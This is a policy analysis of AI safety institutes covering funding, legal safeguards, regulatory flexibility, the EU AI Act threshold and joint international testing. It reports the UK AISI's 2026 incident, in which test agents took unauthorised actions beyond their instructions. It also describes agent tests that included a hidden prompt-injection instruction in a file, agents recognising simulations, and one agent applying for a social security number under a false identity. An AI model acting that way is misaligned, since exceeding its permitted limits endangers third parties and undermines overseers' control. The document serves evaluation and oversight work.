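The US centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it includes a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. On that basis, the UK institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a UK budget of $80 million to $90 million, which is consistent with the £66 million a year that the institute reports.

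| Budget | Amount per year | Compared with the US appropriation |
|---|---|---|
| US centre, appropriation for 2026 | $10 million | 1 |
| US centre, including half of the loan | $15 million | 1.5 |
| US centre under the House bill | $20 million | 2 |
| US centre under the withdrawn amendment | $100 million | 10 |
| UK institute | About $80–90 million | 8–9 |

A budget of $10 million a year limits what the centre can test. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads, that budget pays for 33 people and leaves almost nothing for computing. With so few staff, a few departures can end a line of research.

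The House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would put the centre into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment. He said nobody yet knew how much the centre needed, while Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a $20 million ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Obernolte also proposed removing a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, but withdrew that amendment too.

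After the committee approved it, the bill still had to pass the House and the Senate, and in July Transformer described its passage as only a possibility. The bill will lapse if both chambers have not passed it by 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends. A more ambitious draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million, take the centre out of NIST and let it license private auditors of AI models. That draft had almost no chance of passing in this Congress because most Democrats objected to how broadly it would override state AI laws.

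### Six safeguards and what they would have changed

A government is entitled to redirect a public body. Voters had just elected a new president, and the decision to spend more time on Chinese models was public and open to debate. Safeguards should make such changes visible and slow enough for a parliament to respond, without making them impossible.

If a **founding statute** had set the centre's name and main tasks, Lutnick could not have rewritten its mission and an order on terminology could not have changed its name. But the statute would have kept Burns in post and the reports in publication only if it had covered those matters specifically. A statute also preserves whatever mission the body has when the law passes. The House bill would largely allow the centre to continue its present work, so it would protect the priorities of 2025 rather than those of 2023.

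A **multi-year budget** would have made little difference to the events of 2025 and 2026, because the administration did not use budget cuts to redirect the centre. It would have helped with hiring, since specialists are more likely to leave a company for a post that will still exist in three years. The House bill would authorise funding for six years, but an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still decide each year how much to provide.

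Removing Burns after four days would have been much harder if the law had given the centre a **head with a fixed term**, removable only for misconduct or incapacity. However, US lawyers dispute how far Congress can protect officials from dismissal by a president. A fixed term would not have kept Fall from resigning, and it would not stop a government from waiting for a director to leave and then appointing nobody. The law should therefore also name a deputy who takes over automatically and set a deadline for a permanent appointment.

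The June pause is the strongest argument for a **duty to publish**. The AI Action Plan's instruction had little force because "as appropriate" left the decision to the administration. A real duty would set a deadline, as suggested above for test findings, and specify who may withhold a report and on what grounds. The security concern behind the pause was reasonable for some details, since a full report on a model's cyber skills could help an attacker. A short public summary without those details would normally avoid that problem. If even a summary is too dangerous, the institute could publish a notice that it has tested the model and withheld the results. Because a duty to publish cannot stop officials from discouraging a test, the institute should also publish its list of planned tests so that outsiders notice when one is dropped.

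An **outside board** could have asked in public why Burns had to leave and who had ordered the pause, and insisted that the White House put its informal instructions in writing. An advisory board could not have reversed any of these decisions, and a president who appoints its members can replace them. The board would be stronger if parliament chose some members and the law required the government to consult it before dismissing a director. Choosing members is difficult because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI called for a stronger centre the week before the pause became public. Such support is useful, but a board of developers' allies would replace dependence on the government with dependence on the developers.

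**Pay outside civil service scales** protects an institute's expertise more than its independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a federally funded research centre, which would work for the government but sit outside the civil service. It argues that no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth for the work. Such a centre could pay more and hire faster, as could a company, the form some have proposed for Germany's institute. A centre of this kind might have reduced the departures of 2026. But the department would still choose and fund the centre's projects, so it could redirect the centre by changing the contract.

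The statute and the duty to publish are the best safeguards to start with, because one law can contain both and neither costs much. None of the six safeguards would have given the centre a voice in the export ban, so a government that wants a law mainly to make its institute influential needs a further clause. That clause could require ministers to obtain the institute's assessment before they restrict a model. Ministers could still decide against the assessment, but they would have to explain why in writing.

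### Accountability for the institute's own conduct

An institute that tests dangerous models can itself cause harm, and someone has to be able to hold it to account. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this problem after its test agents took unauthorised actions in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, these actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber security evaluation. Staff noticed unusual data traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the tests within about an hour. The institute found no evidence that the actions had caused harm, but admitted that in several cases this was only because individual people had been vigilant.

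The institute accepted part of the blame. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off some of the developers' filters. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reassess it. Only its general security monitoring caught the traffic. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the permitted limits.

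AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised three changes. Testers would have to justify internet access each time, monitoring would flag or block unauthorised actions as they happened, and test designers would assume that a capable model might exceed its instructions. On 1 October, the institute reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its testing. It had also begun to check past evaluations for similar behaviour.

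AISI responded frankly and fairly quickly, but the response depended on its own goodwill. It investigated itself, decided what had to change and judged when it had changed enough to resume. It planned an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, but it chose the reviewer itself and was still discussing the scope when it disclosed the incident. A less candid institute could have followed the same procedure and told the public much less.

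*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, offers a partial model for incident response. It applies to organisations that evaluate AI agents as well as to those that train them. Its ten voluntary practices include checking containment before restarting an agent, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The meaning of notifying the government is clear for a company, but a government institute needs a named recipient outside its own chain of command, such as the national cyber agency, and a deadline measured in hours.

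Two more rules would close most of the remaining gap in oversight. After a serious incident, a parliamentary committee or the national audit office, rather than the institute, should choose the reviewer, and someone who does not run the tests should have to give approval before testing resumes. The director's protections should allow dismissal for reckless testing, and the duty to publish should cover the institute's own failures as well as those of the models.

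## How a networked structure affects regulatory flexibility

Institutes without legal powers only guide regulation, as CFG put it in 2024, but their structure can still affect how easily a government changes its mind about rules. An institute supplies much of the evidence for new rules, its director may argue for them in public, and it is an obvious candidate to apply them.

Regulatory flexibility covers three abilities, which do not always go together. A government may want to postpone a rule until it knows more, let rules differ between sectors or regions, or revise a rule quickly after discovering a mistake.

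| Ability | Structure that usually serves it better | Main reason | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postpone a rule | Network, by a small margin | No member has a mandate to regulate | Once the rule is law, the legislature usually has to postpone it |
| Let rules differ | Network | Members know their own sector or region | Frontier models are the same product everywhere |
| Revise a rule quickly | Central regulator with delegated powers | One body can decide | The regulator may not use its powers |

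### The case for keeping options open

A government can more easily postpone choosing an approach to regulating frontier AI, or drop one, if it relies on a network, because every member has other work and would survive a change of policy. Suppose it instead creates a single institute, which decides to license every model above a certain size. The institute hires people who know licensing, and developers build compliance departments to deal with them. A few years later, both groups have reasons to resist a different approach, since the staff would lose their role and established companies may like rules that newcomers find hard to meet. The government would then have to overcome the institute's opposition or close it to change the policy.

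China is the leading example. According to Singer and colleagues, its network, CnAISDA, makes no member the "domestic champion" for frontier AI policy, so the Communist Party can decide later who should oversee frontier models, or whether anyone should. The party's immediate priority is economic growth, and binding safety requirements could slow Chinese developers. However, Singer and colleagues describe this flexibility as an effect of the design, which does not prove that officials chose the design for that reason.

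The Chinese state was also flexible before it had a network. It introduced rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, began to regulate deepfakes in 2022 and adopted rules on generative AI in 2023. The final version of the 2023 rules was less restrictive than the draft because the leadership had become more concerned about growth. Since then, Geopolitechs reports, the internet regulator has not rushed to make new binding rules. It keeps its influence through a technical committee that updates a safety framework every year. Much of the flexibility attributed to the network therefore comes from a central regulator.

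Britain and the US have each kept their regulatory flexibility with a single organisation. Britain has had its institute for three years without adopting a law on frontier models, and the Trump administration changed the US centre's mission within months of taking office. Neither body could regulate, so neither had rules of its own to defend. Whether an institute has a mandate to regulate seems to matter more for flexibility than whether it is one organisation or several.

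A network makes it a little easier for a government to postpone rules, because no single director can campaign for them and no member is the obvious one to receive new powers. This becomes a disadvantage when the government decides to regulate, because it must then choose a member to receive those powers or create the central body it had avoided.

### Delay that nobody chose

Unclear responsibility within a network can delay a rule that the government wants. If a minister asks the network whether developers should have to test their models, and each member assumes that another is drafting the answer, no one drafts it. Outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from a deliberate postponement, which the government can end.

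The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems show how much delay can build up when many bodies share a task. The rules cover uses such as lending and hiring, and AI in the safety parts of products. The AI Office is a single organisation, but these rules also depend on national authorities and two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked the two bodies for standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

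Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reports that the Commission blamed the postponement on member states' lack of implementation and on companies' need for time to adapt. A single organisation might also have been late, because the standards are technically difficult, but it could not have blamed its partners. The Commission also could not order the standards bodies to finish.

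Even the postponement was slow, because the dates were in the Act itself. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The European Parliament voted for the agreed text on 16 June 2026, after which the Council still had to approve it (Council of the EU, 2026). The change took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the Act's remaining rules began to apply.

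The European Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. The European Parliament's timeline instead shows fixed dates of December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Fixed dates help companies plan, but if the standards are late again, legislators may have to repeat the procedure.

The extra time also has critics on both sides. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU asks too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus gave more time without fixing this. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, objected to the Commission's proposals from the other side, telling Euronews that someone could lose out on a loan because of a biased model without knowing it. A postponement leaves the people a rule would protect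 without that protection for longer, so somebody should have the job of using the time to improve the rule.

A network that requires unanimity can also fail to adopt a change that most of its members support. Suppose eight members must all agree before the network recommends a new rule, and each has a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that all eight agree is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. With four members it is about 66%. Real members influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but requiring unanimity still favours the existing rules. Majority voting removes most of this problem, if the members accept being outvoted.

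### Rules that differ by sector or region

The case for a network is stronger when rules need to differ between sectors. A health agency knows how doctors use a diagnostic tool, and a banking regulator knows what lenders do with a credit score. If both belong to the network, each can propose rules for its own field. A single institute would have to get this knowledge from outside, and its staff might apply the same general tests to every sector.

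A central body can vary rules too. The Digital Omnibus in *AI Act Documents* requires the Commission to limit certain duties for high-risk AI in regulated products by 2 August 2027. It may do so only where product law already gives equal or better protection, and the overall level of protection must not fall. It must also specify which systems and duties are affected and under what conditions. This gives the central body a lot of work, but companies can find all the exceptions in one place, and no region can weaken its rules to attract investment.

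Varying the rules is less useful for frontier models than for products built on them. A hospital and a bank may use the same model in ways that need different rules. But if the model can help someone build a weapon, lenient rules in one region endanger people in all the others. A country could therefore let its sector regulators set rules for uses of AI, but apply one set of rules to the models.

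### Experimentalist governance

The strongest theory in favour of networks comes from Charles Sabel of Columbia Law School and Jonathan Zeitlin of the University of Amsterdam, who argue that rules can improve through organised comparison. Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, define experimentalist governance by four elements:

1. Central and local bodies, together with outside stakeholders, provisionally agree on broad goals and on ways to measure progress.
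2. The local bodies have wide discretion over how to pursue the goals.
3. In return, they report regularly and take part in a peer review, which compares their results with those of bodies that used other methods.
4. The participants periodically revise the goals, the measures and the decision-making procedures in response to the reviews.

For AI, the shared goal might be that a model's safeguards withstand skilled attackers. One laboratory could hire experts to attack the model, a second could automate the attacks, and a third could pay members of the public for each weakness they find. After six months, the three would compare what each method had missed. They might then adopt the best method for the next round, or change the goal if attackers had found a new approach.

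Sabel and Zeitlin give an example from forestry. The Forest Stewardship Council began certifying sustainable timber in the 1990s, after governments had failed to agree on a treaty, and industry set up rival schemes. Retailers, government purchasers and trade associations then publicly compared the schemes. The rivals raised their standards, and the council made its certification cheaper and more practical. No central regulator ordered these changes. But the process was slow, and in 2011 the schemes still differed on key issues.

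One condition of the theory is strategic uncertainty, which means that the participants can find a good solution only by working on the problem. Sabel and Zeitlin's *Experimentalist governance* describes this as the case where nobody can fix precise goals and methods in advance. Frontier AI fits this description well, since researchers are still working out how to test the models.

The other condition is that no single participant can impose its preferred solution. This is true of the EU's member states and of institutes from different countries, but much less true within one country. China's leadership can overrule any member of CnAISDA, and a British prime minister with a majority can usually get a law through Parliament. Such governments can still choose to experiment, but nothing forces them to continue when the results are inconvenient.

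Experimentalist governance also needs an active centre. Sabel and Simon's *Minimalism and Experimentalism in the Administrative State* describes a central government that gives local units broad discretion but measures and assesses their performance. Sabel and Zeitlin's *New Architecture of Experimentalist Governance* criticises calling the EU "networked", because the word misses how the EU makes rules. Dividing the work among several organisations is therefore only a start. In mid-2025 CnAISDA had nobody to compare its members' results. India's hub is better placed to compare results, provided it sometimes gives two partners the same problem.

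Sabel and Zeitlin admit that such arrangements can be hard to start. Many participants with very different views may never agree on initial goals, and a powerful one may veto solutions it dislikes. They also write that several of their international examples were too new to judge at the time.

Some mistakes with frontier AI may also be too harmful to learn from. Sabel and Zeitlin count American regulation of nuclear power among their examples, so danger alone does not rule the method out. Operators of a dangerous technology can learn from near misses, as long as they report them. This requirement is hard for AI safety institutes to meet, because secrecy may keep the most important results out of the peer review.

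### Revising the AI Act's threshold

A central regulator can revise a rule without waiting for such comparisons if the legislature has delegated the power to do so. The AI Act's threshold for the most advanced models is a good test of this. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations) poses systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the developer. The Commission can also classify individual models as posing systemic risk, including models below the threshold.

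The European Commission's *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so by a delegated act, which changes or adds details to a law without a full legislative procedure. Under *Article 97*, the Commission consults experts from each member state, adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object. Either can extend this period by another three months. The act enters into force if neither objects, or sooner if both clear it. Either can revoke the Commission's power at any time.

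The last stage therefore takes at most six months, plus the time the Commission needs to prepare. The Digital Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, so the time saved may be modest. The greater advantage is political, because a delegated act takes effect unless a majority opposes it, whereas a normal amendment needs majorities in its favour.

The case for using the power is strong. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the computing power used to train frontier models doubles roughly every six months, which means it grows tenfold in about 20 months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the threshold by the end of 2028. Such thresholds work best for a much smaller group, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's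 research centre, which recommends using them to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

Erben and colleagues also suggest raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. But a single increase would not help for long, because *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. A relative threshold that included every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

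Such a threshold would adjust automatically, but a new model could escape the extra duties even if it was as capable as one that had been subject to them two years earlier. Developers would also need reliable figures on their rivals' training runs, and regulators now depend on what companies report about themselves.

The Commission has been slow to act. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states that September on updating the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported a revision that would also let developers rebut the presumption. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI*), although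 observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The original figure was still in force at the end of July 2026.

Some of this hesitation is reasonable. Erben and colleagues warn that training compute has become a weaker guide to capability, partly because models can now improve their answers by computing for longer when in use. A higher threshold might exempt some dangerous models from the extra duties. Frequent changes would also make it harder for developers to plan. Erben and colleagues say they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

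The case shows that a central regulator can have a fast procedure for changing a rule and still not use it. A fixed review date would help, as would requiring the Commission to publish its reasons if it keeps the threshold. National institutes could supply the evidence by testing models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP and comparing the results. The Commission would make the decision, so no institute could block it.

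### When waiting pays

CFG's ideal government would start by gathering information and could switch quickly to firm rules once it knew enough. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how likely the rule is to be wrong, how hard it would be to reverse, and how much harm the delay would do.

In this invented example, a government can adopt a rule now or wait six months for better evidence. If it adopts the rule now and the rule proves wrong, reversing it causes a loss of 50. Waiting causes a loss of 15 because the public goes without protection in the meantime, but the government then knows for certain what the right rule is. If p is the chance that the rule is wrong, acting now has an expected loss of 50p. Waiting is better when 50p is greater than 15, which means p is above 30%. If p is 40%, the government should wait, because acting now has an expected loss of 20.

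The table keeps the chance of error at 40% and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting | Waiting is better if the chance of error is above | Better choice at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 15 | 30% | Wait |
| Delay costs 25 instead of 15 | 20 | 25 | 50% | Act |
| Reversing the rule costs 30 instead of 50 | 12 | 15 | 50% | Act |
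| Waiting removes only half the chance of error | 20 | 25 | 60% | Act |

The second row could describe a network that takes too long. If each month of delay causes a loss of 2.5, the planned six months cause a loss of 15. If the members need ten months to agree, the loss rises to 25, and the government would have done better to act at once. If the chance of error is 40%, waiting is worthwhile for up to eight months.

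Delegated powers can make rules easier to reverse (third row). A government that can correct its mistakes easily has less need to postpone rules, so a fast revision procedure can partly replace the flexibility that a network provides. This works only if somebody uses the procedure, and only for harm that a later correction can limit.

In the last row, the government waits but learns too little. The remaining 20% chance of error adds 10 to the cost of the delay. In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if it removes more than three-quarters of the original chance of error. A network that tests models and compares methods might manage that, but one that only holds meetings probably would not.

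Real governments cannot measure these losses so precisely, and a single catastrophe could outweigh all the others. But they can write down the reasons for a delay before it begins. A government that uses a network to keep its options open should list what the members must find out, set a date for their report and name the minister who will make the decision that day, even if the members disagree.

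## Working with other countries' institutes

The International Network has no authority over its members, so it relies on their voluntary cooperation. The members have worked mostly on how to test models so that different teams get comparable results.

### Members and rules

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. According to its *Mission statement* (2024), members planned to research the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, develop common testing practices, look for shared ways of interpreting test results, and make information and tools available to countries at all levels of development.

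None of this is binding, so a member that skips a joint test or keeps a result to itself breaks no promise. The members "plan" and "intend" to do these things, and each of the four areas is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The statement has no rules on voting, money, admission, a chair or a secretariat. These loose terms made it easy for very different bodies to join, including the EU AI Office, which enforces a law, and institutes that had barely started work.

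The US hosted the network's launch, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the US centre the network's founder. The UK has coordinated the network since December 2025. A coordinator saves a lot of correspondence, since ten members make 45 pairs, but the announcement of the role gives the UK no authority over the other members.

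The network often meets alongside machine-learning conferences, which many researchers and companies attend anyway. It did so in Vancouver in July 2025, in San Diego that December and in Seoul in July 2026. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed nine of the ten members at the Vancouver meeting, all except Kenya.

China, India and Germany have institutes but were still outside the network in July 2026, when its membership was the same as at its launch. None of the three had an official institute when the network launched. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but did not become founding members, while Kenya became one without having signed. Political mistrust and the lack of a central testing body are also obstacles for China. It is unclear why India remains outside, but it has contact with the network, whose members planned to meet at India's AI summit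 in February 2026.

### Four joint tests

Network members have run three joint testing exercises, and two of them followed up with a fourth.

| Exercise | Leaders | Models | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages |
| Languages, first results February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | More than 6,000 newly translated prompts; ten languages |
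| Agents, published July 2025 | Singapore (leaks and fraud), UK (cyber) | Two unnamed models in each strand | 156 tasks in each of nine languages; 119 cyber tasks |
| Data leaks, June 2026 | Singapore, South Korea | Three unnamed models | 12 scenarios, each run ten times per model by each institute |

The pilot used easy benchmarks because its aim was to compare the teams, not to learn about the model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the US team measured 96.4% correct answers on school mathematics problems, the UK team 94.8% and the Singapore team 89.9%. The three teams exchanged code and logs and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answer from the text in different ways. After correcting this, the Singapore team measured 96.2%, which showed that almost all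 of its original 6.5-point gap with the US team had come from the testers' software.

On the second benchmark, which tested reading comprehension, the teams' scores differed in a way that no correction could remove. The US team told the model to reason step by step and spent time optimising its instructions, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. The UK and Singapore teams gave basic instructions and measured 73.3 and 77.5. All three scores are correct, but the US score is closer to what the model can do with expert help, and the other two are closer to what it does for someone who simply asks. A ministry that received only the numbers could not have known this, so institutes that exchange results need to exchange their instructions and settings too.

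Only the US team ran the third benchmark, which covered 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team gave the model examples of step-by-step reasoning only in English, which may have lowered its scores in other languages. The members concluded that they should involve native speakers.

### Testing in ten languages

The next exercise did this. A first version of its report, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), appeared at the time of the Paris summit. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), lists participants from every member of the network except the US.

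The participants translated prompts on privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime, along with jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore tested two models with these prompts in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Another model graded the answers, and human annotators checked the grades and made the final decisions.

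On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 points. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of these attempts acceptably. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

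The results on grading matter more for cooperation between institutes. The grading model disagreed with the human annotators in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, and in 18.9% of cases in Japanese. Often the grader accepted harmful advice because the answer began with a warning. Errors of this size can hide the differences between languages that the exercise was meant to measure. An institute without speakers of a language should therefore be cautious about publishing safety scores for it.

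Even native speakers could not always apply the same standard everywhere, because an answer can be a failure in one country and acceptable in another. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to make the model violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was legal there.

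The exercise's results come from a single run per language, few people checked each language, and some translations were poor. So it provides better evidence about how to test than about how safe the two models were.

### Testing agents

The third exercise moved from testing conversation to testing agents, which can use tools such as email or a file system. The same nine members took part, again without the US, although the cyber strand used test code that the US centre had written. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes both strands.

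In the strand on leaks and fraud, some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but involved a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. A third group was harmless but easy to carry out unsafely, such as posting a list of messages when one of them contained a password. Averaged across languages, one model passed 46% of the tasks and the other passed 23%. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57%.

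These rates reflect skill as well as safety, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to use a tool. In English, about 30% of attempts at harmless tasks failed in these ways. Some agents also recognised that they were in a simulation. One created a false identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while describing the task as an exercise and urging responsible use. It is hard to tell what such an agent would do if it did not recognise the situation as a simulation.

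Grading was less reliable than in the conversation tests. The two grading models disagreed with the human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases, mostly because they were too lenient. But in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans, so no single correction would make their scores comparable across languages.

In the cyber strand, the UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models on 119 hacking exercises. They varied one setting at a time to see which affected the results. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect. Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million didn't help either (tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes). Repeating each task up to five times made the results more certain, but going from five to ten added little.

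Raising the "temperature" setting, which makes a model's output more random, did reduce the number of tasks Model E solved, but it hardly changed Model F's results. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the work, reverses the two models' results. The full report is probably right, because it explains that other settings already limited how random Model F's output could be. A reader of the summary alone could not have noticed the mix-up, which is one reason institutes should publish full reports.

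### The same scenarios in two laboratories

Singapore and South Korea then tested whether two institutes would get the same results if they agreed on nearly everything in advance. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 office and customer-service scenarios in which nobody attacks the agent. In one, the agent has to send meeting notes to everyone who attended, but leave out a remark about suing the other company. Both institutes used the same three models, the same scoring criteria and the same grading model, but each built its own software.

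No model was fully correct and safe in every scenario. Between 16.7% and 58.3% of Singapore's runs were fully correct and safe, depending on the model and the set of scenarios, compared with 15.0% to 35.0% of South Korea's. Because the scores differed, Baek and colleagues conclude that reproducing results is difficult.

However, part of the difference comes from how the institutes counted. Singapore excluded 17 runs from its percentages because the agent had not finished within the limit. The table counts those runs as unsuccessful, so every figure is out of 60.

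| Scenarios written by | Model | Fully correct and safe in Singapore's runs | Fully correct and safe in South Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 10 | 9 |
| Singapore | B | 35 | 21 |
| Singapore | C | 14 | 16 |
| South Korea | A | 12 | 12 |
| South Korea | B | 20 | 19 |
| South Korea | C | 10 | 11 |

Counted this way, the two laboratories agree closely in five of the six rows, with 66 successes for Singapore and 67 for South Korea. The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, where it was almost perfectly safe in both laboratories but completed the tasks correctly much more often in Singapore's. Similar totals can hide differences. On the Korean scenarios, for example, Model C met about 90% of the correctness criteria in Singapore's completed runs but only 74% in South Korea's. The result is still encouraging, because it shows that two institutes with separate software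 can reach similar overall conclusions if they agree on the criteria and on how to count unfinished runs.

### A new name and a first guide

In December 2025 the network dropped "safety institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented this as a renewed focus on the science of testing. The UK and the US had both removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes earlier that year. The new name describes the network's work more accurately, since its joint tests had been about measurement from the start.

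Members describe the network's purpose in different ways. The British minister responsible spoke of making trust "the foundation of progress". Two months later, NIST wrote that the US centre took part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence", and that it would continue to advocate for US interests. These aims can coexist while members discuss how to count correct answers, but they would be harder to reconcile if the network had to decide whether to admit China.

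At the San Diego meeting, members agreed on eight points, which they published in February 2026. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agreed, for example, that testers should state their purpose in advance, describe their methods so that others can repeat the test, and consider different languages and cultures. They left five questions open, including what information testers should share and what testers should do first when money is short.

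The network's first guide to best practice followed in July 2026, when the members met in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for third-party evaluators, meaning testers outside the companies that develop the models. It covers tests that software can grade, and assumes that the tester uses an existing test. The main recommendations are:

- Decide why the test is necessary and define exactly what it should measure before choosing a benchmark.
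- Check whether the benchmark is too easy for current models, and whether a model may have seen the questions in training.
- Always score different models in the same way, but adapt the instructions to each model if the aim is to find out what it can do.
- Compare a sample of automatic grades with human judgements.
- Keep full records of every run, including the settings and the exact version of the model.
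- Look for cheating, such as searching for the answers online, and for signs that the model knows it is under test.

The guide also warns against the common mistake of improving the instructions on the same questions that produce the final score. It suggests trying out ideas on two to five questions, using 70–80% of the questions to improve the instructions, and keeping the remaining 20–30% for the final test. This split makes the final score imprecise on small benchmarks. With 200 questions, about 50 might remain for the final test. If a model answers 80% of those correctly, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, larger than any gap between teams in the pilot. With 500 final questions, it would be about 3.5 points. The guide therefore treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, because the number of final questions matters more than their share of the total.

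The guide does not cover agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, judgements by subject experts, tests of how a model tends to behave, or studies of how much a model helps people do something harmful. These tests matter most for frontier models, so an institute cannot build its own programme on the guide alone. The guide also does not cover how to interpret results, although shared interpretation was one of the four areas in the mission statement. It leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice, and how to detect that a model has recognised a test when its output does not mention this.

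Starting with the simplest tests was still reasonable, because ten governments could agree on them within 20 months, partly by building on draft guidance from NIST. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the next guidance will pay particular attention to agents. Individual members have also begun to answer the open questions. France's institute advises testers with few resources to ask first which result would change a decision, and to start with a light test that shows whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

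### What to share with whom

The joint tests used public benchmarks and models already on the market, so the participants gave away few secrets. The British and American institutes also hold more sensitive information, because they test models before release. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposed a way to decide what the two institutes should share with the rest of the network.

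Thurnherr sees three benefits in sharing. Sharing helps governments agree on what good safety practice is, which spares companies conflicting demands and makes it harder for them to move to the country with the weakest standards. It builds trust in the two countries that host leading developers. It lets other institutes contribute to the research instead of repeating it.

The main risks of sharing information are that companies stop cooperating if an institute passes on their secrets, and that a leak helps criminals or rival states. Sharing also takes staff time. And if every institute adopts the same methods, they may all miss the same problem.

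An institute should therefore share information by default, unless it is commercially sensitive or leaking it could advance AI capabilities or endanger security. In those cases, the institute should not share it with the whole network, though it might share it with a close ally. Unclear cases need an individual decision. The table applies this rule to the main types of information.

| Information | Main benefit | Main risk | Thurnherr's proposal |
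|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons from building an institute; research plans | Newcomers develop faster and duplicate less | Low | Share |
| Standards for tests and risk management; definitions of incidents | Common expectations of developers | Low | Share |
| Testing software | More institutes can run tests | Low | Share |
| Early research results | Less duplicated work | Could reveal ways to make models more capable | Decide case by case |
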